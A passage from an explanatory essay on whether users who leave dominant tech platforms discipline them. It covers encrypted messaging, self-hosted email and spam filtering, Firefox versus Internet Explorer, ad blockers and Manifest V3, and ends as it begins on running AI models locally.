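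In May WhatsApp put the terms into effect but dropped the threat to delete accounts. It told iMore that most people who had seen the update had accepted it and that WhatsApp was still growing. Later that month it also gave up a plan to restrict the accounts of people who refused.

These were concessions to people who stayed, so WhatsApp was disciplined, but only slightly. Users got more time and could ignore the notice, but the terms stayed the same. Departures were probably part of the reason, since WhatsApp would hardly have bought those advertisements unless it feared losing more people. Governments were also pressing it. Turkey's competition authority opened an investigation within days, and India's technology ministry asked WhatsApp to withdraw the policy. In November 2024 India's competition regulator fined Meta (formerly Facebook) about $25 million over the 2021 terms.

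### Encryption that companies have withdrawn

Meta added optional end-to-end encryption to Instagram's direct messages in 2023. It removed the option on 8 May 2026, so it can now read messages, pictures, videos and voice notes, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. A spokesperson told Information Age that very few people had turned encryption on, and that anyone who wanted it could use WhatsApp. Police forces and child safety groups had pressed Meta over encrypted messages for years, so low use may not have been the only reason.

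Sifaoui (2026) objects in *Built to fail* that Instagram had made low use almost certain by leaving the feature off by default and offering it only in some regions. Low use also makes a feature easy to remove, because few people miss it. Meta had little to lose, since anyone who left Instagram's messages for WhatsApp would still be its customer.

*Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reports that TikTok has also decided against end-to-end encryption for its messages. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its optional end-to-end encryption for online backups, after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access. WhatsApp has kept its encryption. Removing it would be harder, because every chat carries an encryption notice and three billion people would see it disappear.

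### Signal in 2026

HackerNoon put Signal at more than 70 million active users in early 2025, while Pixel Envy's *WhatsApp Is the World's Default Communication App* quotes 40 million. Both figures are between 1% and 3% of WhatsApp's three billion users.

A non-profit foundation has run Signal since 2018, so no owner can sell it to an advertising company. Acton co-founded the foundation and gave it $50 million, so some of the money from WhatsApp's sale to Facebook went to a rival. In 2023 Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, expected the service to cost about $50 million a year by 2025, or roughly a dollar per user. Signal relies mainly on donations and began selling its first paid feature, backup storage, in September 2025.

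Signal still depends on companies it does not control. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced in November that the app would try to stop the AI assistants built into iPhones and Android phones from reading messages on the screen, as it had already done with Microsoft's Recall. The encryption protects a message only until the phone displays it. Whittaker called the assistants an "existential threat" to Signal. Nearly all of its users run it on Apple's, Google's or Microsoft's systems, and they would have to replace their phone or computer to escape the assistants.

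## Running your own email server

Signal users can write only to each other, through servers that one foundation runs, but no single organization owns email. Its main protocol, SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), has been a public standard since 1982, and free programs such as Postfix implement it. Anyone who registers a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, can run a mail server for it and write to any Gmail user the same day. They don't have to persuade friends to switch, so they avoid the network effect that kept people on WhatsApp.

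Email is a test of whether an open standard is enough to let people leave a dominant provider. SMTP defines how one server passes a message to another, but the receiving server can still refuse the message, delete it or file it as spam.

### From a home server to a Gmail inbox

Suppose Carol runs a server in her house for the domain carol.example and writes to you at your Gmail address.

1. Her server asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, which machines accept mail for gmail.com. Every domain owner publishes this information in an MX ("mail exchanger") record.
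2. Her server connects to Google's through port 25, the channel that mail servers use among themselves. Many broadband companies block this port for home customers because infected PCs use it to send spam, so the message may never leave her house. If it does, the two servers exchange names and switch to an encrypted connection, which Google requires.
3. Google's server looks at the numerical IP address that the connection comes from. It expects a reverse DNS record that links the address to a named machine, and usually only the company that supplies the address can create one. Microsoft is stricter about homes. In Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, the company warns that it may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, which internet companies assign temporarily and most households have. The receiver decides alone here.
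4. The receiver checks the address against blocklists of known spam sources and against its own record of what the address has sent. Some blocklists are public and others private, and a listing can cover a whole range of neighbouring addresses. The receiver alone decides which lists to use and how much they count.
5. The SPF check (Sender Policy Framework) follows. Carol has published a list of the IP addresses that may send mail for carol.example, and Google's server confirms that hers is on it.
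6. For the DKIM check (DomainKeys Identified Mail), Carol's server has signed the message with a private key. Google's server verifies the signature with the public key in her DNS records, which shows that her domain sent the message and that nobody altered it.
7. The DMARC check compares the results with the "From" line that you see. A spammer could pass SPF and DKIM with a domain of his own and still write your bank's name in that line. DMARC requires at least one of the two checks to have succeeded for the domain in the "From" line. Carol also publishes a policy asking receivers to reject failed messages, put them in the spam folder or do nothing. Google usually follows such policies but doesn't have to.
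8. Gmail's spam filter chooses between your inbox and your spam folder. Google lists the IP address, domain and authentication among the things it weighs, along with feedback from users. Google alone decides how to weigh them. You have some influence, since Gmail is less likely to treat a message as spam if the sender is in your contacts.

An experienced administrator can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC in an evening. Whether other providers deliver the server's mail depends partly on its reputation, which the administrator may not be able to see. Google's Postmaster Tools shows senders their standing, but it may omit data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy.

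Carol's low volume also makes her statistics look bad. Google's *Email sender guidelines* tells all senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, and Google calculates this rate daily. If Carol writes to five Gmail users in a day and one of them clicks "Report spam" by accident, her rate is 20%. To stay under the limit with one complaint, a sender must send at least 334 messages that day.

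Receivers have good reason to distrust new addresses. Suppose 1,000 new addresses start sending mail in a week. Spammers own 950 of them and send 10,000 messages from each, while the other 50 belong to people running their own servers, who send 20 each. Of about 9.5 million messages, only 1,000 are legitimate. A filter that distrusts every new address will make few mistakes overall, but most of them will affect people running their own servers. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud networks also send a lot of phishing, but most of their mail is legitimate, so a receiver that refused all of it would anger its own customers.

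### How concentrated email has become

MX records are public, so researchers can see who handles a domain's mail. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, followed 93,538 popular domains from 2017 to 2021. The share using Google or Microsoft rose from 34.1% to 39.3%, and the share running their own servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. More than a quarter of the domains that gave up their own servers moved to Google or Microsoft, a larger share than moved to all the other top 100 providers combined. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 0.3% ran their own servers in 2021.

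The newest figures come from Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026). Berezin works for a marketing company and scans about 659,000 popular domains every day.

| Measurement | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

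Self-hosting did not triple after 2021. Berezin's figure of 22.4% is probably too high, because he identifies a provider by the machine name in the MX record. A company can give Google's machine a name of its own and be counted as running its own server. Liu and colleagues, whose method catches most of these cases, found one when they connected to the mail server for gsipartners.com and Google's server replied. Berezin's series, which goes back to 2016, shows the share of domains with their own servers halving from 44.6%, though part of that fall may reflect a change in the list of popular domains in 2022. He puts the next-largest named provider, the security company Proofpoint, at 1.9%.

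These counts give a tiny company's domain the same weight as a bank's. Toorop, in *Who is "really" running email?* (2025), tried to measure traffic instead, by counting the lookups that mail servers made through Quad9, a free DNS service. Microsoft's Outlook accounted for 14.6% of lookups, domains that handled their own mail for 14.4% and Google for 11.1%. More than half of the lookups came from the Netherlands and Germany, so the figures mainly reflect Europe. The self-run group also included laposte.net, the French post office's mail service, so its 14.4% is weak evidence about people like Carol. None of these studies counts home servers separately.

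Microsoft handles a still larger share of the mail that passes through intermediate servers. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues examined 105 million such messages that reached customers of a Chinese mail company in 2024. Microsoft's servers were on about 70% of the routes. The sample excluded messages sent directly from one server to another, as Carol's would be.

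### Half of Hill's mail still reached Google

By 2014 Benjamin Mako Hill had run his own email server for almost 15 years. A few years earlier he had asked his friend Peter Eckersley, a privacy expert at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, why he used Gmail. Eckersley answered that Google would have his mail anyway if all his friends used Gmail. Hill (2014) later wrote a program to find out how much of his own mail Google had. It checked every message he had kept since April 2004, when Gmail began, for signs that it had passed through Google's servers. This also identified Gmail users like Eckersley, whose address was at another domain.

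About a third of Hill's mail had come through Google. Because his mail included automatic messages from shops and banks, he also calculated Google's share of only the messages he had replied to, assuming that his replies went back to Google. That share was 57% in 2013 and 51% in the first months of 2014. He was spending hundreds of dollars a year and hours of work on his server, and Google still had about half of his personal correspondence.

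The share of your mail that Google holds depends on whom you write to. A researcher in Lyon adapted Hill's program for his own archive, which went back to 1998, and reported in *Communications Stats* that Google had about 15% of his mail. His employer had about 90%, because most of his correspondence was professional.

One person's departure from Gmail does little to limit what Google holds, because the sender's and the recipient's providers each have a copy of every message. If Google handles half of all mailboxes, it has a copy of 75% of the messages between people picked at random, since only a quarter pass between two people who both use other providers. When one Gmail user leaves, Google still gets the half of her mail that she exchanges with its other users. Hill could have hidden the contents of his messages with PGP, but only if his friends had used it too.

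### Carlos Fenollosa gives up

Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish programmer, described a longer struggle in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022). He started his home server in 1999, then moved it to a rented virtual machine in a data centre when he found that most other servers refused mail from home IP addresses. He set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC, reverse DNS and encryption, joined Microsoft's and Google's programmes for senders, and got full marks from a service that tests mail servers. He had used the same IP address for ten years and had never sent spam from it.

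Large providers still put his messages in spam folders or deleted them without telling anyone. In September 2022 he pointed his domain's MX record to a big provider. He blamed permanent blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, so that one spammer can ruin the reputation of everyone in the same range. Yahoo, for one, does consider the reputation of a sender's whole network, according to its *FAQs*.

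Fenollosa asked providers to limit a first block to ten minutes and later ones to a day, a week and a month, and to stop blocking whole ranges of addresses. He also wanted them to send a daily notice of the mail they had deleted and to let honest operators prove themselves by doing some paperwork or paying a fee. He called their treatment of these operators deliberate, though he admitted in a footnote that he was probably exaggerating. His evidence can't show a motive, since a company that only wanted to filter spam cheaply would behave in much the same way.

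Others still manage it. One reader who had hosted his own mail for 12 years replied that Outlook occasionally blocked him, but a few emails usually got the block lifted within a day. He advised others to rent from a hosting company that keeps spammers out. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for his family, commented on Berezin's article that Gmail usually marks his messages as spam and Hotmail tells him he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist is normally Microsoft's private one, and that its removal form sometimes works and sometimes gets no answer.

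These accounts come from volunteers, so they can't show how often self-hosting fails. But Fenollosa followed the recommended practice and still failed, so the outcome depends on more than skill. Receivers' mistakes can also block mail from honest operators. In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a problem that was causing it to reject mail from some IP addresses at higher rates.

### The sender rules of 2024 and 2025

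In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require large senders to authenticate their mail. Microsoft later announced similar rules for its consumer services (Puneeth, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, 2025).

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Large sender | About 5,000 messages a day or more to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no published number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and related accounts |
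| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Limit on spam reports | 0.3% | 0.3% | None in the 2025 rule |
| Marketing mail | One-click unsubscribe | One-click unsubscribe | No one-click requirement |

Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements* gives Yahoo's limit as 0.3%. Google adds up all mail from the same main domain, and a sender that reaches the threshold once permanently counts as a large sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Senders of any size need SPF or DKIM, reverse DNS and an encrypted connection to reach personal Gmail accounts.

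The penalties have become harsher. Microsoft had planned to send failing messages to the junk folder, but shortly before the start date it decided to reject them, saying this would avoid confusion about missing mail, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the messages that break its rules.

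The case for the rules is strong. If receivers can verify who sent a message, they can judge the sender by its past behaviour, and a bank's address becomes harder to forge. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had cut unauthenticated mail to Gmail users by 75%. Google later counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024. These figures measure compliance, and spammers can authenticate their own domains, so spam itself must have fallen by less.

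Many senders did only the minimum. Google and Microsoft accept a DMARC policy in which the domain owner requests no action against forged mail. Berezin found that 458,467 of the domains he scanned had published a policy in July 2026, but only 46.9% of those policies were set to full enforcement. More than 58,000 domains had copied the same minimal line exactly.

Fenollosa had met the technical requirements before they existed, so the rules were not what defeated him. Carol can meet them too, and she sends far too little to count as a large sender, but that also makes it harder for her to get help. Google intervenes in delivery problems only for large senders that meet all its requirements, so a company that sends 10,000 advertisements a day can ask for a review and Carol can't. Yahoo lets new senders ask for a review and may adjust their reputation afterwards, but it doesn't promise that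 their mail will reach the inbox.

### Did independent operators change anything?

Independent operators had some influence on email authentication standards. Meng Weng Wong, whose small company Pobox sold email forwarding, led the design of SPF from 2003 by combining other engineers' proposals. Larger companies had more influence on the later standards. DKIM grew out of designs by Yahoo and Cisco, and a group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal published DMARC in 2012.

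There is little sign that independent operators influenced the rules of 2024 and 2025. Google's announcement quoted a Yahoo executive as its partner and didn't mention people who run their own servers. The 5,000-message threshold spares them the strictest requirements, but Google said it set the threshold because attackers hide among badly configured large senders. The published rules don't include Fenollosa's main requests, which were limits on how long and how widely a provider may block. Google does return an error code when it rejects a message, which partly answers his complaint about silent deletion, but a sender gets no notice when a message goes to the spam folder.

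It is just as hard to find an improvement that a provider made to keep users who might otherwise have hosted their own mail. The largest improvement in free email came from commercial competition. When Google launched Gmail in April 2004 with a gigabyte of storage, Hotmail offered 2 megabytes and Yahoo 4. Within a few months, Yahoo had raised its allowance to 100 megabytes and Microsoft had promised 250. Tens of millions of people who stayed with Yahoo and Hotmail benefited, so this is a clear case of competition disciplining providers.

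The open standard helped Gmail, because its first users could write to Hotmail users straight away. The openness of email did restrain the dominant providers of 2004 in this way, but it worked through a rich company offering a service that beginners could use. In 2007 Google also let people read Gmail free through IMAP, a standard that makes it easy to copy a whole mailbox elsewhere. This helped people who planned to leave, but also everyone who wanted Gmail on a phone.

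Spam filtering also weakens the pressure that self-hosting could exert. In the earlier calculation, when the highest switching cost was 10, the incumbent charged 6 and lost 40% of its users. If unreliable delivery reduces the alternative's value from 8 to 4, the incumbent's best price rises to 8 and only 20% of its users leave. Google and Microsoft can make a private mail server worse, even without meaning to, whenever their filters mark a legitimate message as spam, whereas Microsoft couldn't do this to Linux once someone had installed it.

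### Small paid providers

People can leave Gmail without running a server by paying a company such as Fastmail or Proton a few dollars a month to host their mail. These companies have staff to deal with blocklists, and they send enough mail to build a reputation as senders. One reader of OSNews, a technology site, pays $10 a month for a mail host that lets him create about 300 addresses, and he deletes any that start to attract spam. Another called self-hosting a "real drama" but found it easy to avoid the big companies.

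These providers are much smaller than Google. Google handled mail for 28.5% of the popular domains that Liu and colleagues studied in 2021, compared with 1.3% for Zoho and 0.8% for Rackspace. Proton, which also sells other privacy services, announced in 2023 that it had passed 100 million accounts, most of them free. Gmail already had 1.5 billion users in 2018.

Local companies do better in some countries. Toorop cites work by Tobias Seijsener on domains ending in the national codes of Switzerland, Estonia, France, Sweden and Slovakia. In each, a local company handled mail for the most domains, often because it also hosted the websites. Microsoft ranked higher in all five when Toorop counted lookups instead, so the local firms' customers probably get less mail on average.

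A person with her own domain can switch between these companies by changing her MX record, and her address stays the same. Fenollosa did this when he gave up his server, and he could leave his new provider the same way. A domain costs roughly $10 to $20 a year, and many mail companies guide customers through the set-up. But most people have an address ending in gmail.com or outlook.com, which they can't take with them. To leave, they have to give a new address to every friend, bank and shop that has the old one. Paid providers must also get through the same filters as Carol, since Google doesn't accept requests from email companies to exempt their mail from its checks.

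## Firefox, ad blockers and the browser makers

A private mail server depends on Google and Microsoft to accept its messages, but a web browser only has to work with the sites its user visits. In the early 2000s most sites roughly followed public standards that any browser maker could implement. Firefox, a free browser popular at first with technically minded people, took a few per cent of users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft resumed work on a product it had almost abandoned. People who believe that skilled minorities restrain dominant firms usually cite this example.

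### A browser nobody was improving

Microsoft included Internet Explorer with Windows and by 2001 had used it to defeat Netscape, whose browser had once led the market. Internet Explorer held roughly 95% or 96% of use from 2002, according to surveys cited in Bekker's *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (2005). Microsoft disbanded the browser's team shortly after releasing version 6 in 2001, according to Lindberg's *Dean Hachamovitch*, a magazine interview with the manager who later rebuilt the team. In June 2003 the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *Internet Explorer 7.0*, a post on his blog Joel on Software, that there had been "virtually no work" on the browser for a couple of years.

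That May, a Microsoft manager had told users in an online chat that the company would issue no more separate versions of Internet Explorer and would improve it only through new versions of Windows. When reporters asked, a Microsoft representative admitted that the company had not decided what to do, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's browser play*. By early 2005 Microsoft was telling customers to wait for the next Windows, which it expected to ship in 2006 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2005). Anyone who wanted a better Internet Explorer would therefore have had to buy a new operating system.

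Meanwhile, Internet Explorer was becoming dangerous to use. In June 2004, criminals planted code on hacked websites that infected the computers of visitors who used it, and the US government's computer emergency team listed switching to another browser among the ways to reduce the risk.

### Leaving took a few minutes

Netscape had published its browser's code in 1998, and the Mozilla project that grew out of it released Firefox 1.0 on 9 November 2004. Bekker reported that people downloaded it 25 million times in 100 days. It was free, installed in minutes, copied the user's bookmarks and opened the same websites. It also blocked pop-up advertisements and could open several pages as tabs in one window. People could switch even if their friends didn't, and anyone who ran into trouble could still open Internet Explorer.

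The main remaining obstacle to switching to Firefox was a weaker form of the applications barrier that held back desktop Linux. Some web designers had tested their pages only in Internet Explorer. *Internet Explorer Loses More Ground to Firefox* (Galli, 2006) reported on interviews by the consultancy Janco with companies that had gone back to Internet Explorer, many of them because some sites looked and behaved differently in Firefox. The problem shrank as Firefox gained users, because an online shop that lost one visitor in ten to a broken page had a reason to fix it. Desktop Linux never had enough users to give most software companies a similar reason to support it.

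Skilled people adopted Firefox first. In *My Firefox vs. IE stats*, Cutts (2006) described a show of hands among more than 1,000 website owners at a Las Vegas conference, where Firefox users outnumbered Internet Explorer users by two or three to one. Among the general public, Internet Explorer users outnumbered Firefox users by about six to one. Skilled users also chose the browser for other people. One administrator wrote to Microsoft's browser team in 2005 that he had just made Firefox the default on all his company's computers, and many enthusiasts installed it for their families. BetaNews' *Firefox Continues to Gain Market Share* (2006) noted that the browser's share often rose at weekends, when people used their own machines instead of their employers'.

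| Date | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 90.3% | 4.6% | – |
| End of 2005 | 85.1% | 9.6% | – |
| End of 2006 | 79.6% | 14% | – |
| November 2008 | 69.8% | just over 20% | under 1% |
| January 2010 | 55.3% | 31.6% | 6.0% |
| January 2012 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 28.4% |
| January 2016 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 57.8% |
| September 2026 | – | 6.0% | 65.7% |

The first four rows come from the analytics firm Net Applications, as reported in Redmond Channel Partner's *Firefox Held Nearly 10 Percent Share at Year's End* (2006) and by Computerwoche (2007) and Fortune (2008). The other rows are StatCounter's desktop figures, so part of the jump between 2008 and 2010 comes from the change of source.

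### Why Microsoft started again

On 15 February 2005 Bill Gates announced that Microsoft would release Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP, without waiting for the next version of Windows. Firefox then had 5.7% of browser use by one count and 8.5% by another. Dean Hachamovitch, the head of the browser team, explained in the blog post *IE7* that customers, analysts and business partners had welcomed Microsoft's last security update but wanted more, sooner, and on XP. He said they had been asking about its plans "with increasing urgency". He did not name Firefox, and neither his post nor Microsoft's *Gates Highlights Progress on Security, Outlines Next Steps for Continued Innovation* (2005) described the move as a response to a rival.

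Channel Insider's *Microsoft Changes Course* (2005) presented Internet Explorer 7 as a way to stem defections over security and missing features. eWeek's *Microsoft Security Leaves Some Users Behind* (2005) reported a rival theory, that Microsoft was worried about Google and Yahoo, which were rumoured to be preparing their own browsers. Microsoft was more candid a year later, when Gates told a conference that "we waited too long for a browser release" and Hachamovitch said "We messed up", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft releases Beta 2 of IE7, as Gates apologizes for long wait* (2006). Hachamovitch also told Lindberg that he had studied rival browsers while developing version 7, because it would have been arrogant not to.

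Even without Firefox, security failures would have forced Microsoft to improve its browser. It had already tightened Internet Explorer and added a pop-up blocker in the XP update of August 2004, three months before Firefox 1.0. It would also have put a new browser into the next Windows, Vista, which went on sale in January 2007. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006, with tabs, a search box and a filter against fraudulent sites. Firefox probably deserves most credit for the free release to XP, which gave hundreds of millions of owners these features without having to buy Vista. Windows 2000 owners did not get Internet Explorer 7, although several administrators asked for it.

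Regulation explains less of the timing. After an American appeals court ruled against it in June 2001, Microsoft agreed to let computer makers remove the Internet Explorer icon (Dyck, 2001, in *Microsoft Sees Light (At Last)*). This protected rivals but did not improve Internet Explorer, which stagnated for the next three years. The European Union did not make Microsoft offer Windows users a choice of browsers until 2010, when Firefox already had about 30% of the market.

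Firefox's 6% to 8% of users were enough to make Microsoft improve Internet Explorer, although the company had kept its Windows price unchanged in the face of Linux. Internet Explorer was free, so Microsoft had no revenue to give up on the users who were staying anyway, and improving the browser cost it only the salaries of a development team. Microsoft also had a good deal to lose, because Judge Jackson had found in 1999 that it feared Netscape as a base on which developers could write programs that would run on any operating system, and a popular Firefox revived that danger.

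Web designers who had moved to Firefox kept criticizing Internet Explorer, though Hirschman had feared that leaving might silence critics. They still had to make their sites work in Internet Explorer for everyone else, and they filled Hachamovitch's comment page with requests to fix the way the browser displayed pages. Microsoft made more than 200 changes to page layout handling in version 7, which still didn't fully support the standard.

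### Chrome overtakes Firefox

People kept leaving Internet Explorer after version 7 came out, but most of them eventually chose Google's Chrome, released in September 2008, over Firefox. Chrome was fast, and Google could advertise it on the most visited page on the web. It passed Firefox in November 2011, by 25.69% to 25.23%, according to The Sociable's *Chrome on track to become world's dominant browser, overtakes Firefox globally*. Phones made Firefox's position worse, because most people use the browser that comes with the phone, usually Chrome or Apple's Safari.

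In the third quarter of 2026, Firefox accounted for 7.40% of human web traffic from desktops and 0.66% from phones, or 3.65% overall, according to Cloudflare data in TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Chrome accounted for 68.60%. Microsoft gave up writing its own browser engine, the part that turns code into a visible page, and since 2020 has built Edge on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Firefox helped end Microsoft's control of the browser market, but within about ten years Google was in much the same position.

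### Paid by the company it competes with

Firefox is free, but Mozilla earns money from it through search engines, which pay browser makers a share of the advertising revenue from searches that start in the browser. Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's finance chief, testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of the organisation's revenue and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue comes from Google. Google, which makes the competing browser Chrome, therefore provides roughly three quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

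In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments of this kind to Apple, phone makers and browser developers. Del Rey (2024), in *Forget Apple, the biggest loser in the Google search ruling*, suggested that Mozilla could suffer most. The government asked Mehta to ban the payments, but he refused in September 2025 (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

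Mehta reasoned that if Google could not pay, a browser maker would have two options. It could keep Google as its default for nothing, which would save Google billions and leave it with most of the searches. Or it could sell the position to a weaker search engine, which would pay less, partly because Google would no longer be bidding and partly because many users would switch back to Google. Muhlheim had told the court that Mozilla's American revenue "would drop precipitously" and that the resulting loss of users could put Firefox out of business. Mehta thought this risk, along with possible harm to phone makers and their customers, was reason enough to allow the payments, though he accepted that they might also keep rivals out. He banned exclusive contracts and barred Google from making its payments conditional on holding the position for more than a year.

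Google has appealed against the ruling, and so have the federal and state governments, which still want the ban. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) supports the governments, arguing that Mehta condemned the payments but left them in place. Mozilla told the appeals court in August 2026 that it might have to leave the browser market without the payments, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026).

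Mozilla depends on Google's money, but it has sometimes designed Firefox in ways that go against Google's interests. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many of the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between sites, and Google earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google also gets valuable searches in return for its payments. Mozilla switched Firefox's default search engine to Yahoo in the United States from 2014 to 2017, though it later told the court that its users preferred Google.

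Firefox does little to check Google's dominance in search. Mozilla says it takes no side in the wider case, but its interests match Google's on the remedy most likely to weaken Google's hold on search. Firefox also has too few users for Google to worry about losing many more Chrome users to it. It still gives people who dislike Chrome an alternative, and its engineers help shape web standards, but both depend on a contract that Google could decide is no longer worth the price.

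### Ad blocking, a much larger minority

An ad blocker is usually a browser extension, a small program that adds a feature to the browser. When a page requests an advertisement, the extension checks the address against a list of known advertising servers and cancels the request if it matches. Installing one takes a minute, and volunteers maintain the lists for everyone else.

Far more people block ads than ever used desktop Linux, but estimates vary with the method. Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, estimated 912 million users worldwide in 2023, about a sixth of everyone online. Eyeo sells advertisers access to those users, so it benefits from a high number. In surveys, around three people in ten say they use a blocker at least sometimes, which may overstate regular use. Malloy, McNamara and colleagues (2016), in *Ad Blockers: Global Prevalence and Impact*, measured browsers directly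 and found blockers in 18% of those in the US and 37% of those in Germany. A fair estimate is that between a fifth and a third of desktop users block ads, with large differences between countries.

Websites and advertisers first responded by making a deal with Adblock Plus. From December 2011 the blocker by default let through "acceptable" advertisements that met its limits on size and placement. Small sites pay nothing, but a company that gains more than ten million extra ad views a month pays the blocker's developer, Eyeo, normally 30% of the extra revenue. The *Financial Times* reported in 2015 that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were paying. Adblock Plus users saw plainer advertisements, but the deal didn't change what everyone else saw.

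Ad blocking later disciplined the industry in the full sense, because it improved the web even for people who had never installed a blocker. In October 2015 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the trade body for online advertising, apologised for slow and intrusive advertising in a statement that, like Hachamovitch's, included the words "We messed up". In 2017 Google said that annoying advertisements were leading some people to block all advertising, which hurt the sites that depend on the income. From February 2018 Chrome removed all advertising from sites that persisted with the worst formats, such as pop-ups and videos that start playing with sound. By then 42% of the sites that had failed Google's test had fixed the problem. The change also suited Google, whose own advertisements mostly passed the test.

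### YouTube and Manifest V3

In 2023, Google's YouTube began warning people with ad blockers that they were breaking its terms. After a few videos, it blocked playback until they allowed ads or paid for a subscription. YouTube argued that ads keep the service free for billions of viewers and pay video creators. *Wired* reported that hundreds of thousands of people uninstalled ad blockers that October, while others looked for ones that still worked.

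YouTube had little reason to make concessions to people who block advertisements. Suppose a site has 100 viewers, 10 of whom use blockers, and earns $1 from each of the other 90. If it cut its advertising by a quarter and all 10 turned off their blockers, its revenue would fall from $90 to $75. Under the same assumptions, the cut would raise revenue only if more than a quarter of viewers had been using blockers. If the site instead refused to play videos for them, it would gain $1 from each one who gave in. Each one who left would take no revenue away, and the site would save the cost of sending them videos. Few would leave, because the videos they want are on YouTube.

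Google also controls the browser in which most blockers run. In 2018 it proposed a new system for Chrome extensions, called Manifest V3. Under the old system, Chrome paused each request and let the extension decide, by any method, whether to allow it. Under the new one, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them itself.

Google gave privacy, security and speed as its reasons. An extension that inspects every request can see everything its user does online, and Google said in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since January 2018 used this ability. Critics replied that malicious extensions could still watch requests under the new rules, since Google was removing only the ability to block them. Engineers at Ghostery, which makes a blocker, tested the speed claim in 2019 and found that most popular blockers typically took less than a millisecond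 to decide whether to block a request.

Google made some changes in response to complaints from experts. It had proposed a limit of 30,000 rules, fewer than the most popular filter list contained. It later guaranteed each extension 30,000 and let extensions share a further 300,000, and it postponed the switch to the new system several times. In 2024 and 2025 it switched off the old extensions, including uBlock Origin, which had more than 30 million users on Chrome. uBlock Origin's developer offers a simpler version that meets the new requirements.

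The loss for ordinary users seems to have been small so far. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared old and new versions of four popular blockers on many websites and found no significant drop in the number of advertisements or trackers blocked. Tests like this can't settle the critics' longer-term worry that a site such as YouTube can change its methods faster than a blocker with fixed rules can follow.

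Firefox kept the old extension interface, so a Chrome user who wanted the full uBlock Origin could switch and have it back within minutes, but hardly anyone did. StatCounter put Firefox's share of desktop use at a little over 6% in mid-2024, before Chrome began switching off the old extensions, and at 6.0% in September 2026. Google changed the rules for ad-blocker users without losing a noticeable number of them.

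Google removed the worst advertisements for all Chrome users but made it harder to block the rest. Improving Chrome cost Google little and gave people less reason to block advertisements, whereas showing fewer on YouTube would have reduced its revenue from every viewer. In 2005, improving Internet Explorer likewise cost Microsoft little and gave people less reason to switch to Firefox, which Microsoft had no practical way to stop them installing.

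### Mozilla's claim about AI

Mozilla now presents the browser story as a precedent for AI. *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla's 2026 report, argues that openly released models have nearly caught up with closed ones. In it, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that one company once tried to own the way into the web, that an open community prevented it, and that "the same play is running again, one layer up."

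The history of Internet Explorer supports him, but his version leaves out Chrome. It also assumes that an AI model resembles a browser in the ways that mattered in 2005. Firefox ran on the computer people already had, did everything most of them needed and took minutes to install. Microsoft could match it without giving up any revenue. Each of these points needs checking for AI models, starting with what it takes to run one at home.

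## Running AI models on your own hardware

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on text. To answer a question, a program splits it into tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and uses the parameters to calculate which token should come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

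The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own or its partners' servers, and users send their questions to those servers. Local AI means downloading an open-weight model and running it on hardware you control, so no company sees your questions or can withdraw the model. The software is free, and starting it is now almost as easy as installing Firefox. But a capable model needs much more fast memory than most computers have.

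### From download to first answer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model designed for people's own computers, on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, explains how to run it in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

1. The user types one command to install llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers.
2. A second command downloads Muse Glimmer and starts it.
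3. The user opens a page in the browser, which comes from her own machine and not from the internet, and types a question.

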